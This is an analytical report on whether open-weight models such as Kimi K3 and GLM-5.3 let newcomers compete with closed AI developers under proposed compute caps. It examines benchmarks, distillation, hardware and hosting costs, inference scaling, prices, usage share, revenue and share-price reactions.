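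The results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, are just as mixed. It outscores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined test of agents, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a report on a study by the analyst firm RedMonk, places K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index but tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical work. RedMonk thinks rank matters less than whether a model is good enough for a wide range of uses. In its view, closed models first reached that level in November 2025, and open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026.

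Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, by extending post-training on the same base model. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert notes that the new model beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a third of the parameters, and beat Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Lambert accepts the scores as real but expects GLM-5.3 to be narrower than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable tasks, such as programming, while OpenAI and Anthropic support a much wider range of customers.

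Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. PYMNTS reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that covers only financial research. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### How developers with less compute keep up

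These developers have far smaller budgets than their closed rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

Developers of open-weight models have been able to follow closed ones closely partly because they can read what others publish. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the pre-training techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 techniques he listed for DeepSeek-V3. Other developers now borrow from DeepSeek. GLM-5.2, for example, adapts DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which the model consults only selected parts of a long text at each step (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). Open publication also helps incumbents, who are equally free to use DeepSeek's methods.

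Scarce compute also gives developers a reason to look for efficient designs. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses what a model keeps in memory about earlier text. The company's group relative policy optimization reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by comparing several answers to the same question instead of using a second model to judge them. Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers innovate faster overall, because incumbents can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.

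Repeating a result is easier than finding it, partly because the follower knows it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. But a follower still has to work out the details and then complete a training run, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also still need to do their own research, and they use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

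Distillation passes on a model's abilities more directly. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and the version with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, against 71.5 percent for R1. Distillation from R1 can work with only about 4 billion training tokens. The resulting models may be less capable outside the areas the data covers, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts.

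How much open-weight developers have gained by distilling closed models is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this. Epoch AI suggests that one of them, MiniMax, may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens from Claude, which Lambert considers enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The White House stepped up similar accusations against Chinese companies in late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared. According to @IT, closed developers describe such distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights.

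Lambert nevertheless argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 with more compute and in more environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error). Copying another model's answers does not supply the environments or the systems to run them at scale. Developers can buy some of what they need, and Lambert reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese AI developers. Epoch AI agrees that distillation cannot replace this kind of training, but still considers distillation the most convincing explanation it examined.

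Release schedules make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Lambert estimates that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs for months. Open models therefore compete with closed ones that are several months old, and the incumbents probably have much better models in-house. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If so, the delay explains little of the recent narrowing they report, but it still hides part of the gap.

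### Which of these methods would survive a cap

Most ways of catching up need little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), which is below even the reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. Training a model the size of Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 100 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That would need approval but would be well within the limit for post-training. Aguirre's rules would restrict distillation much more, because they add the stronger model's compute to the total.

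There would also be enough compute for new research. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cataloged 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments behind each one. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount because they only made an existing calculation run faster and could be tested without a full training run.

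Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. About half would have been possible if no project could have used more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, so the compute limits alone would not have prevented most of this work.

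The figures could be too high or too low. Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failures and many of the large tests that confirm a method works at scale. Researchers facing a cap would economize, so some of the larger projects might have fit within it. The catalog also covers only pre-training, while much recent progress, including all of GLM-5.3's gain over GLM-5.2, has come from post-training.

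Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total per project grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett expects caps at those levels to slow progress somewhat. But his totals include every experiment in a project, while the caps proposed so far apply to each training run separately. A project that used 10^24 FLOP across dozens of runs could therefore comply with a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

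Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would slow research dramatically only if they were very tight, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures such as legal restrictions. Scher and colleagues' draft does so by banning some research and its publication, which would cut followers off from new methods. Followers could still use everything published before the ban, including the designs of existing open-weight models.

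### What happens to the lag when the frontier stops

A six-month lag means open models today match the closed models of six months ago. Without a compute cap, open models never quite catch up, because the closed models keep improving. Under a cap, an incumbent's best model might stay the same for years. Open models would then either catch up completely or remain a fixed distance behind, depending on what the rules allow their developers to do.

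If open models kept improving at their recent rate of about 14 points a year, they would cover an 8-point gap in about seven months. On private tests, it would take 8 to 10 months. Something similar happened in 2023 and 2024, when closed models improved slowly after GPT-4 and open ones nearly caught up. But Meta did this by using far more compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about 47 times as much as Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open model a year earlier, and a cap could rule out another increase of that size.

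More recent progress has depended less on larger training runs. Kimi K2.5 came out 13 months after DeepSeek-V3 and scores 15 points higher on the May 2026 index, with only about 1.8 times the training compute. Both were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If research remained legal, a cap at that level would allow this kind of improvement to continue, and open models could plausibly match a frozen frontier within a year or so. That is faster than the catch-up formula suggests if efficiency triples each year, probably because followers could still learn from the incumbents' models. The estimate is less reliable if the incumbents' pre-cap models are much larger than those open developers have matched so far.

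Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, post-training would be the main way to improve open models of this size, and GLM-5.3 shows how much it can add to an unchanged base model. It is unclear whether post-training could produce a gain that large within the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP. Incumbents could also post-train their stronger pre-cap models, so open models would narrow the gap only if they improved faster.

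If research restrictions also stopped progress in methods, the gap on the day the cap took effect could last indefinitely, and its size would depend partly on luck. On April 6, 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was 9.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.5. Two weeks later, Kimi K2.6 cut the lead to 6.1 points, and three days after that GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 7.8. The real gap could be larger than these figures, because an incumbent might have trained a better model that it had not yet released. If the rules exempted every model trained before the cap, the incumbent could release it afterward, and no newcomer could lawfully train an equivalent.

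## What a newcomer with the weights still lacks

The second premise is that a newcomer can compete if it can download an open-weight model as good as anything an incumbent sells. Economists use the term complementary assets for the other things a firm needs to profit from a technology, such as a car maker's factories and dealers. For AI, *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four points at which incumbents can obstruct rivals: computing resources, data, access to models and the distribution of products. Free weights directly remove only the obstacle to model access.

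### Chips to run the model

A model has to be loaded into the fast memory attached to AI chips to run. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be in memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, they take up 1.4 TB. The files Moonshot published total 1.56 TB, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

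Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, have 1,280 GB of memory in total, too little to run K3. But their draft measures a cluster by its computing speed, not its memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 by this measure but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s have 2,256 GB, enough to hold K3 with almost 700 GB left for the text it is working on. A newcomer could therefore run K3 outside the monitored facilities by buying H200s instead of H100s.

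A single server can also be powerful enough to require monitoring. Kimi's model card on Dell's site lists a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible with K3. By Nvidia's figures, that server is about as fast as 18 H100s. The older Kimi K2.6 is much easier to host. Local AI Master's *Kimi K2.6* puts its size at about 520 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one server with eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 in 2025.

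| Hardware | Memory (GB) | Speed in H100s | Holds Kimi K2.6 | Holds Kimi K3 | Could stay unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 | 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 | 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 | 18 | Yes | Yes | No |

Serving paying customers takes more hardware than this minimum. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, and *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) prices them at about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million. Spread over four years, that is $600,000 a year, or just over a dollar an hour for each chip. The chips draw almost 45 kilowatts at full load, which would add about $40,000 a year for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

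A newcomer with free weights avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running a copy of the model. The chips for a three-month training run at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $40 million. A developer also has to pay for training before it has any customers, whereas a firm that only runs a model can add chips as customers arrive, though it may eventually need a great many. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while a popular model needs thousands to serve its users adequately.

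Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a firm with 64 connected H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, with at least 14 days' notice. Monitored facilities could keep running existing models, so these rules would not shut a newcomer out. But the newcomer would need approval to acquire more chips, while an incumbent would start with a large stock.

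### Renting from a host, and who owns the infrastructure

Small firms have little reason to buy chips. 快刀青衣 estimates that a small or medium-sized firm would pay between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month to use K3 through Moonshot's paid interface. A firm paying 50,000 yuan a month would take 28 years to spend what the 64 chips cost. Most newcomers would therefore run the model on someone else's hardware.

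David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this dependence central to a critique published in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that open models can bring transparency and let others reuse and extend a system, but argue that openness does not by itself redistribute power, because a few large companies own the infrastructure for building and running AI at scale. On this view, a successful open model mainly brings business to the cloud companies, some of which are incumbents or have invested in them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion.

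Defenders of open weights can reply that chip owners compete with one another. The developer of a closed model decides who may host it, whereas many companies can serve the same open weights. A host that raises its price or turns a customer away loses the business to another. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that five hosting companies supported K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights: Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean. Willison (2026) counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing hosts.

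Figures on market concentration give the reply some support. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, about the same as a market split equally among seven companies. But a moderate score does not prove that customers can switch easily. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, warn that firms come to depend on the cloud services they have already built on.

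The critique is stronger further up the supply chain. Three companies supply almost all high-bandwidth memory, which K3 needs in large quantities, and that market scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into a finished AI chip, scores 8,100. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Every host and every incumbent depends on these suppliers. Akimitsu considers a loss of supply a greater danger than higher prices, because each input is a small part of the final cost. A shortage would hurt newcomers most, because incumbents would already have their chips.

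K3's licence also limits competition among hosts. Most of the providers Willison found charged the same price as Moonshot. A company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed this threshold. A well-funded startup with little revenue could afford the $2.4 million of chips and host K3 without an agreement, but it would need one once it passed the threshold. One commenter on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights, argued that no company below the threshold could afford the hardware, so in practice every host needs permission. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence has no such condition.

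### Why a training cap moves competition to inference

A firm with more chips can get better results from the same weights. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they work for longer, and K3 has three effort settings. The firm can also run more copies of the model at once, either to divide up a large job or to attempt the same problem many times and keep the best answer.

A cap frees the chips that an incumbent would otherwise use for larger training runs. A company with 100,000 chips would need only about 1,300 of them for a three-month run at 10^25 FLOP, and it could use most of the rest for inference. Once open models had caught up, more inference would be one of the few ways left to offer better results than a rival.

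Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how much extra inference is worth. In terms of training compute, it amounts to:

equivalent increase in training compute = (increase in inference compute)^0.7

Ten times the inference compute is therefore worth about five times the training compute, and a hundred times is worth about 25. If training efficiency triples each year, a fivefold increase equals about a year and a half of progress, and a 25-fold increase equals almost three years. The exponent is uncertain, as the research Ord cites suggests that ten times the inference compute is worth between 3 and 10 times the training compute. That research also dates from 2021 and 2023, before the first reasoning models.

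Later results confirm that the effect can be large, but they don't settle the exponent. In OpenAI's 2024 results for o1, the model's score in a mathematics competition rose with the compute it used on the problems. Ord also points to o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

K3's model card shows that the same weights can do much better with additional software. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, K3 scores 43.5 percent unaided and 56.0 percent with tools. On ZeroBench, a set of hard visual puzzles, running Python code raises its score from 23 to 41 percent. A newcomer can get much of this software free. On the programming test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 percent with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3 percent with the independent mini-SWE-agent. The card gives scores only at the highest effort setting, so it does not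 show what longer reasoning adds.

Extra inference helps most in mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer, and in tasks that take people a long time. With many methods, more compute eventually adds nothing. A rival with more chips would therefore have little advantage over a newcomer selling translation or routine customer service, but could have a large one over a newcomer selling an automated programmer.

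An incumbent's size makes this advantage look larger than it is. A company with a hundred times as many chips as a newcomer and a hundred times as many customers has no more compute per customer. It gains only if it has spare chips or diverts them from customers to its own research. Ord expects heavy inference to make open weights less valuable to their users, who have to pay for it themselves. But he also thinks it might leave more room for smaller companies. When each additional customer is expensive to serve, a supplier gains less from having a huge number of customers.

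Newcomers could also use more inference to make up for a weaker model. GPT-5's estimated training compute is 6.6 times a cap of 10^25 FLOP. By Ord's rule, a model trained at that cap with the same methods could match GPT-5 by using about 15 times as much inference on each answer. A model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need about 400 times as much. A customer might pay for that much inference on a few valuable problems but not for everyday use, and the incumbent could also run its own model for longer.

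### Post-training and customer data

Free weights give a newcomer a base model to adapt. Moonshot also published code for running K3 efficiently and tools for operating agents at scale, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports.

K3 can supply some of the post-training skill a newcomer lacks. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can post-train another model. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 36.6, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6 but behind Claude Fable 5 at 41.4.

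Memory is a bigger obstacle than a compute cap would be. Standard methods for updating all of a model's parameters take roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For K3, that is about 45 TB, or the memory of 560 H100s. Lighter methods, which train a small set of added parameters, need far less. Scher and colleagues would allow 10^22 FLOP without approval, which is enough to train K3 on about 16 billion tokens.

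Firms that rent a hosted copy may have less freedom than those that run their own. Databricks, a data and AI company, bars customers from using the Kimi models on its platform, or their outputs, to build or improve competing products. A newcomer that wants to develop a rival model would have to use another host or run K3 itself.

Good post-training also needs good examples, and a company with spare chips can make them. Ord explains the method through AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It started with a model that could quickly suggest promising moves. For each move in thousands of practice games, a search ran the model many times and found better moves than the model could suggest alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search, which made the next round of searching stronger. Developers of language models can do something similar by letting a model reason at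 length, checking its answers and training on the best ones.

Incumbents could use their spare inference capacity in this way under a cap. Scher and colleagues include "iterative self-play" in their definition of a training run, so the draft would probably count the computation in a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. It is less clear whether the cap covers the computation a company uses to generate examples before a training run begins.

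Incumbents also learn from their customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that pre-training data gives no lasting advantage because most of it comes from the public internet. In its account, any lasting advantage lies in fine-tuning data and in what a supplier learns while working with particular customers. Released weights may reflect what their developer had learned by then, but a newcomer gets neither the underlying records nor anything incumbents learn afterward.

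How much a newcomer's lack of data matters is disputed. Marty and Warin regard control of data as a barrier to entry that reinforces the advantage of having more compute. They also describe the opposing view that startups can get enough data from open datasets, data markets and synthetic examples, and that a smaller model trained on the right data can beat a larger one. That view seems most plausible for specialized products. A newcomer that serves hospitals needs medical records that the owner of a general chatbot may not have either. The newcomer can also learn from its customers without sharing their data with a rival, because it runs its own copy of the model.

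### Distribution through existing products

An incumbent can add its model to an office suite or phone that people already use. A newcomer with an identical model has to persuade each customer to adopt another product, and free weights do not help with that. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* describes the major clouds as the main route to corporate customers for companies like Moonshot, so a newcomer may depend on a company that also sells a competing model.

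Competition law can sometimes open these channels. Marty and Warin cite the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. They read it as supporting a duty to give a rival access to a platform when exclusion would make the rival's product less attractive, even if the rival could survive without access. Such a duty would help a newcomer reach users more than another free model would.

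In 1956, AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license more than 7,800 patents without charge. Corrigan cites research that found a 15 percent increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, with small and medium-sized companies responsible for a significant share of the new patents. But the settlement also barred AT&T from entering other industries, so newcomers there did not have to compete with it. Open weights do not restrict AI incumbents in this way, and they can use the same weights to follow a newcomer into any market it opens up.

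### Trust and support

Businesses that rely on a model want someone to fix its faults and take responsibility when it fails. Downloaded weights don't come with anyone to do this, although a host may offer some support for a fee. The developer's reputation also matters. The White House's distillation accusations include Moonshot, and Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that officials also accuse it of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not publicly responded when K3's weights came out. An American firm that builds on K3 has to consider whether its customers will object or its government will restrict the model.

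In other ways, open weights are easier to trust. A firm can run them on its own premises, so its confidential data stays there. Independence from the supplier can also be a selling point, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* makes this case for governments. In February 2026, the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. Users of a closed model can lose access in a dispute like this. A newcomer offering open weights could attract customers who worry about losing access, but the largest of them may have enough chips and staff to run the weights without the newcomer's help.

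## What open releases have done to prices, usage and revenue

Strong open-weight models have been available since January 2025, long enough to show their effect on incumbents' businesses. An open release can lower prices, take a share of usage, or reduce incumbents' profit and control over their customers. One effect can occur without the others. In a fast-growing market, for example, a developer can lose share every month while its revenue rises.

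### Prices

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that anyone could serve the same weights, so the cost of renting chips limited R1's price.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found similar competition among other open models on the routing service OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. On average, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

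Moonshot set a much higher price for Kimi K3. The table shows prices per million tokens in July 2026. Its last column gives the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and so also reflects how many tokens each model uses.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
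| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used so many of them that running the whole index cost only 29 percent less. K3 also ran at about half the speed. The cheapest model to run was Grok 4.5, which is closed, so open releases are not the only source of price competition.

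It is less clear that cheap open models make incumbents lower their own prices. In Nagle and Yue's five months of data, prices within each family of models hardly moved, even though open models were catching up. A year later, customers were saving money mainly by switching to cheaper models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the average price per token on the developer platform's routing service, AI Gateway, fell in July 2026 only because of this switching. With June's mix of models, the average price would have stayed about the same.

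Incumbents have also cut some prices. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that OpenAI made one of its flagship models five times cheaper in July 2026 and that Anthropic took 20 percent off Claude Opus in September. It cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. Open weights probably contributed to these cuts, but nobody has measured how much, and there are other possible causes. Better methods lower costs for every developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other.

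### Share of use

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January 2026 to 33 percent in June, Dawn reports. Taboga's estimates start earlier, include xAI as well, and exclude any open models the four companies have released.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four companies (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
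| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

A year after DeepSeek released R1, the four companies' share of use on OpenRouter was almost the same as in the week of the release. It then fell by nearly two thirds in six months. The number of their tokens customers used still almost tripled from January to July, because total use on OpenRouter grew almost eightfold. Open models and smaller suppliers took most of that growth.

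Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of paid inference in 2025. Requests sent directly to a developer's own service, including everything people type into ChatGPT, don't pass through it. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5 percent, and Sacra estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that those fees came to $140 million a year at July 2026 rates. Its customers were therefore spending about $2.8 billion a year on models, a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue alone.

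OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Nagle and Yue expect them to use open models more than other buyers do, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare models. But the data also omit a large amount of open-model use, by companies that run the weights on their own chips or rent them directly from a host. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one of the hosts, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, almost five times OpenRouter's daily total in July. That was also twice what OpenAI's paid developer interface handled at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume may have grown since. A company can evidently reach this scale with models that others trained, which is good evidence for the second premise.

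Vercel's gateway serves finished applications, so it gives a better picture of business use. The table combines several months of its data. The August figures come from Hürriyet Daily News, and some of the earlier ones come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
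| April | 11% | Under 4% | Over 60% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | Over 50% | – | Nearly two thirds |

Vercel's July figures include only four open-weight suppliers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so they probably understate total open-weight volume. But that volume may come from a minority of heavy users. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June.

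Google's traffic on the gateway fell by about 29 percent from June to July. Its share of tokens dropped from 24 percent to 10.7 percent, while the total number of tokens grew by 59 percent. Most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, whose cheapest model, V4 Flash, handled more tokens than all of Google's models together. The change was concentrated in consumer products such as personal assistants, where a cheap model is often good enough.

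### Spending and revenue

Open models earn much less than their share of use suggests. In Nagle and Yue's data, they accounted for about 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue. In one week of September 2025, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of the tokens used for programming, the largest category of work, but Anthropic collected more than 80 percent of the money.

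The market therefore looks competitive when measured by tokens but concentrated when measured by spending. Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares, at about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. Anthropic's 65 percent share of spending on Vercel's gateway would alone contribute more than 4,200. One gateway is too small to count as a market in competition law, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the measure used.

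The first sign that open models could win more valuable work came in July. Their share of spending more than doubled, with nearly all of the gain going to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The combined share of the four largest closed developers fell to 89 percent, after seven months at or above 93 percent. Google accounted for most of that drop. But total spending grew by 37 percent, so the four still took in at least 22 percent more than in June. Vercel values every request at list price, so these figures ignore any discounts.

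Reported revenue has also kept rising. Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report that draws on the company's October prospectus rather than leaks, puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $16.3 billion, with the second quarter almost 15 times as high as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or $67 billion a year, which is consistent with the leaked figure. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's revenue was about $70 billion a year. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June was $300 million.

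Anthropic might have grown faster without open competitors. Its quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, while K3 and GLM-5.2 were spreading. Mowshowitz puts more weight on customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and on a stronger product from OpenAI, and also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

Open releases have not visibly hurt Anthropic's profits so far. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half, but most of it came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares. Open releases could still hurt the company later. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that differences between advanced models may narrow, and since late 2025 it has committed at least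 $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it would still owe if its prices fell sharply.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They calculate that moving this work to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent. Extrapolating to the whole market gives savings of about $24.8 billion for 2025, but the sample covers less than 1 percent of that market.

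Customers may have had good reasons for choosing closed models. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models and lack of information, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some closed models may also have been better in ways that benchmarks miss, especially since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

The source of the premium matters a great deal to a newcomer. If customers pay extra because a closed model does better work, the premium should shrink as open models catch up, but if they pay because switching is too much trouble, it could outlast the gap in capability.

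PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has 54 percent of the enterprise market for AI coding. It argues that a rival model cannot easily displace a tool that companies have built into their testing and compliance systems. Taboga adds that users accumulate conversation histories, access policies and prompts written for one model.

Lock-in cannot easily explain Anthropic's price premium on Vercel's gateway, where changing models takes one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three quarters moved at least a tenth of their work to different models. Anthropic still charged 4.4 times the average price of everyone else's tokens, up from 3.4 times in June. Quality on difficult tasks seems a better explanation for these customers, though it may explain less about a large company that has trained thousands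 of employees on one product.

### How share prices reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices are another kind of evidence, because they reflect how investors expect a release to affect future profits. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared closing prices across two short periods: January 24 to 27, 2025, for R1, and July 15 to 17, 2026, for K3. The R1 period begins four days after DeepSeek released the model, because investors reacted only once early data on its use had circulated. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so for them Taboga used futures on cryptocurrency exchanges that let investors bet on the companies' value.

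| Company or index | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Z.ai | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |

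The broad American indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia fell most after DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model very cheaply, which raised fears that AI companies would need fewer chips. Those fears proved wrong, or at least premature. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

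K3 came with no such claim about costs, and Taboga reads its release as news that another credible supplier had entered the market at the existing price. Z.ai and MiniMax, which depend on selling models, lost far more than Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses. He concludes that open weights shift profits within the industry instead of eliminating them. Companies that sell access to a model and have little else come under pressure, while those with distribution, infrastructure or close customer relationships can profit from cheaper models. He compares this to the spread of free software in the 1990s, after which companies such as Microsoft and Amazon built profitable services on programs they did not own.

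Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these movements. Each period overlapped with an earnings season, and the second also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider drop in semiconductor stocks. He did not adjust for any of these. The futures may also have traded too thinly to be informative. Moonshot had announced K3 but not yet published its weights when prices fell, so the figures cannot separate the effect of open weights from that of a strong new competitor.

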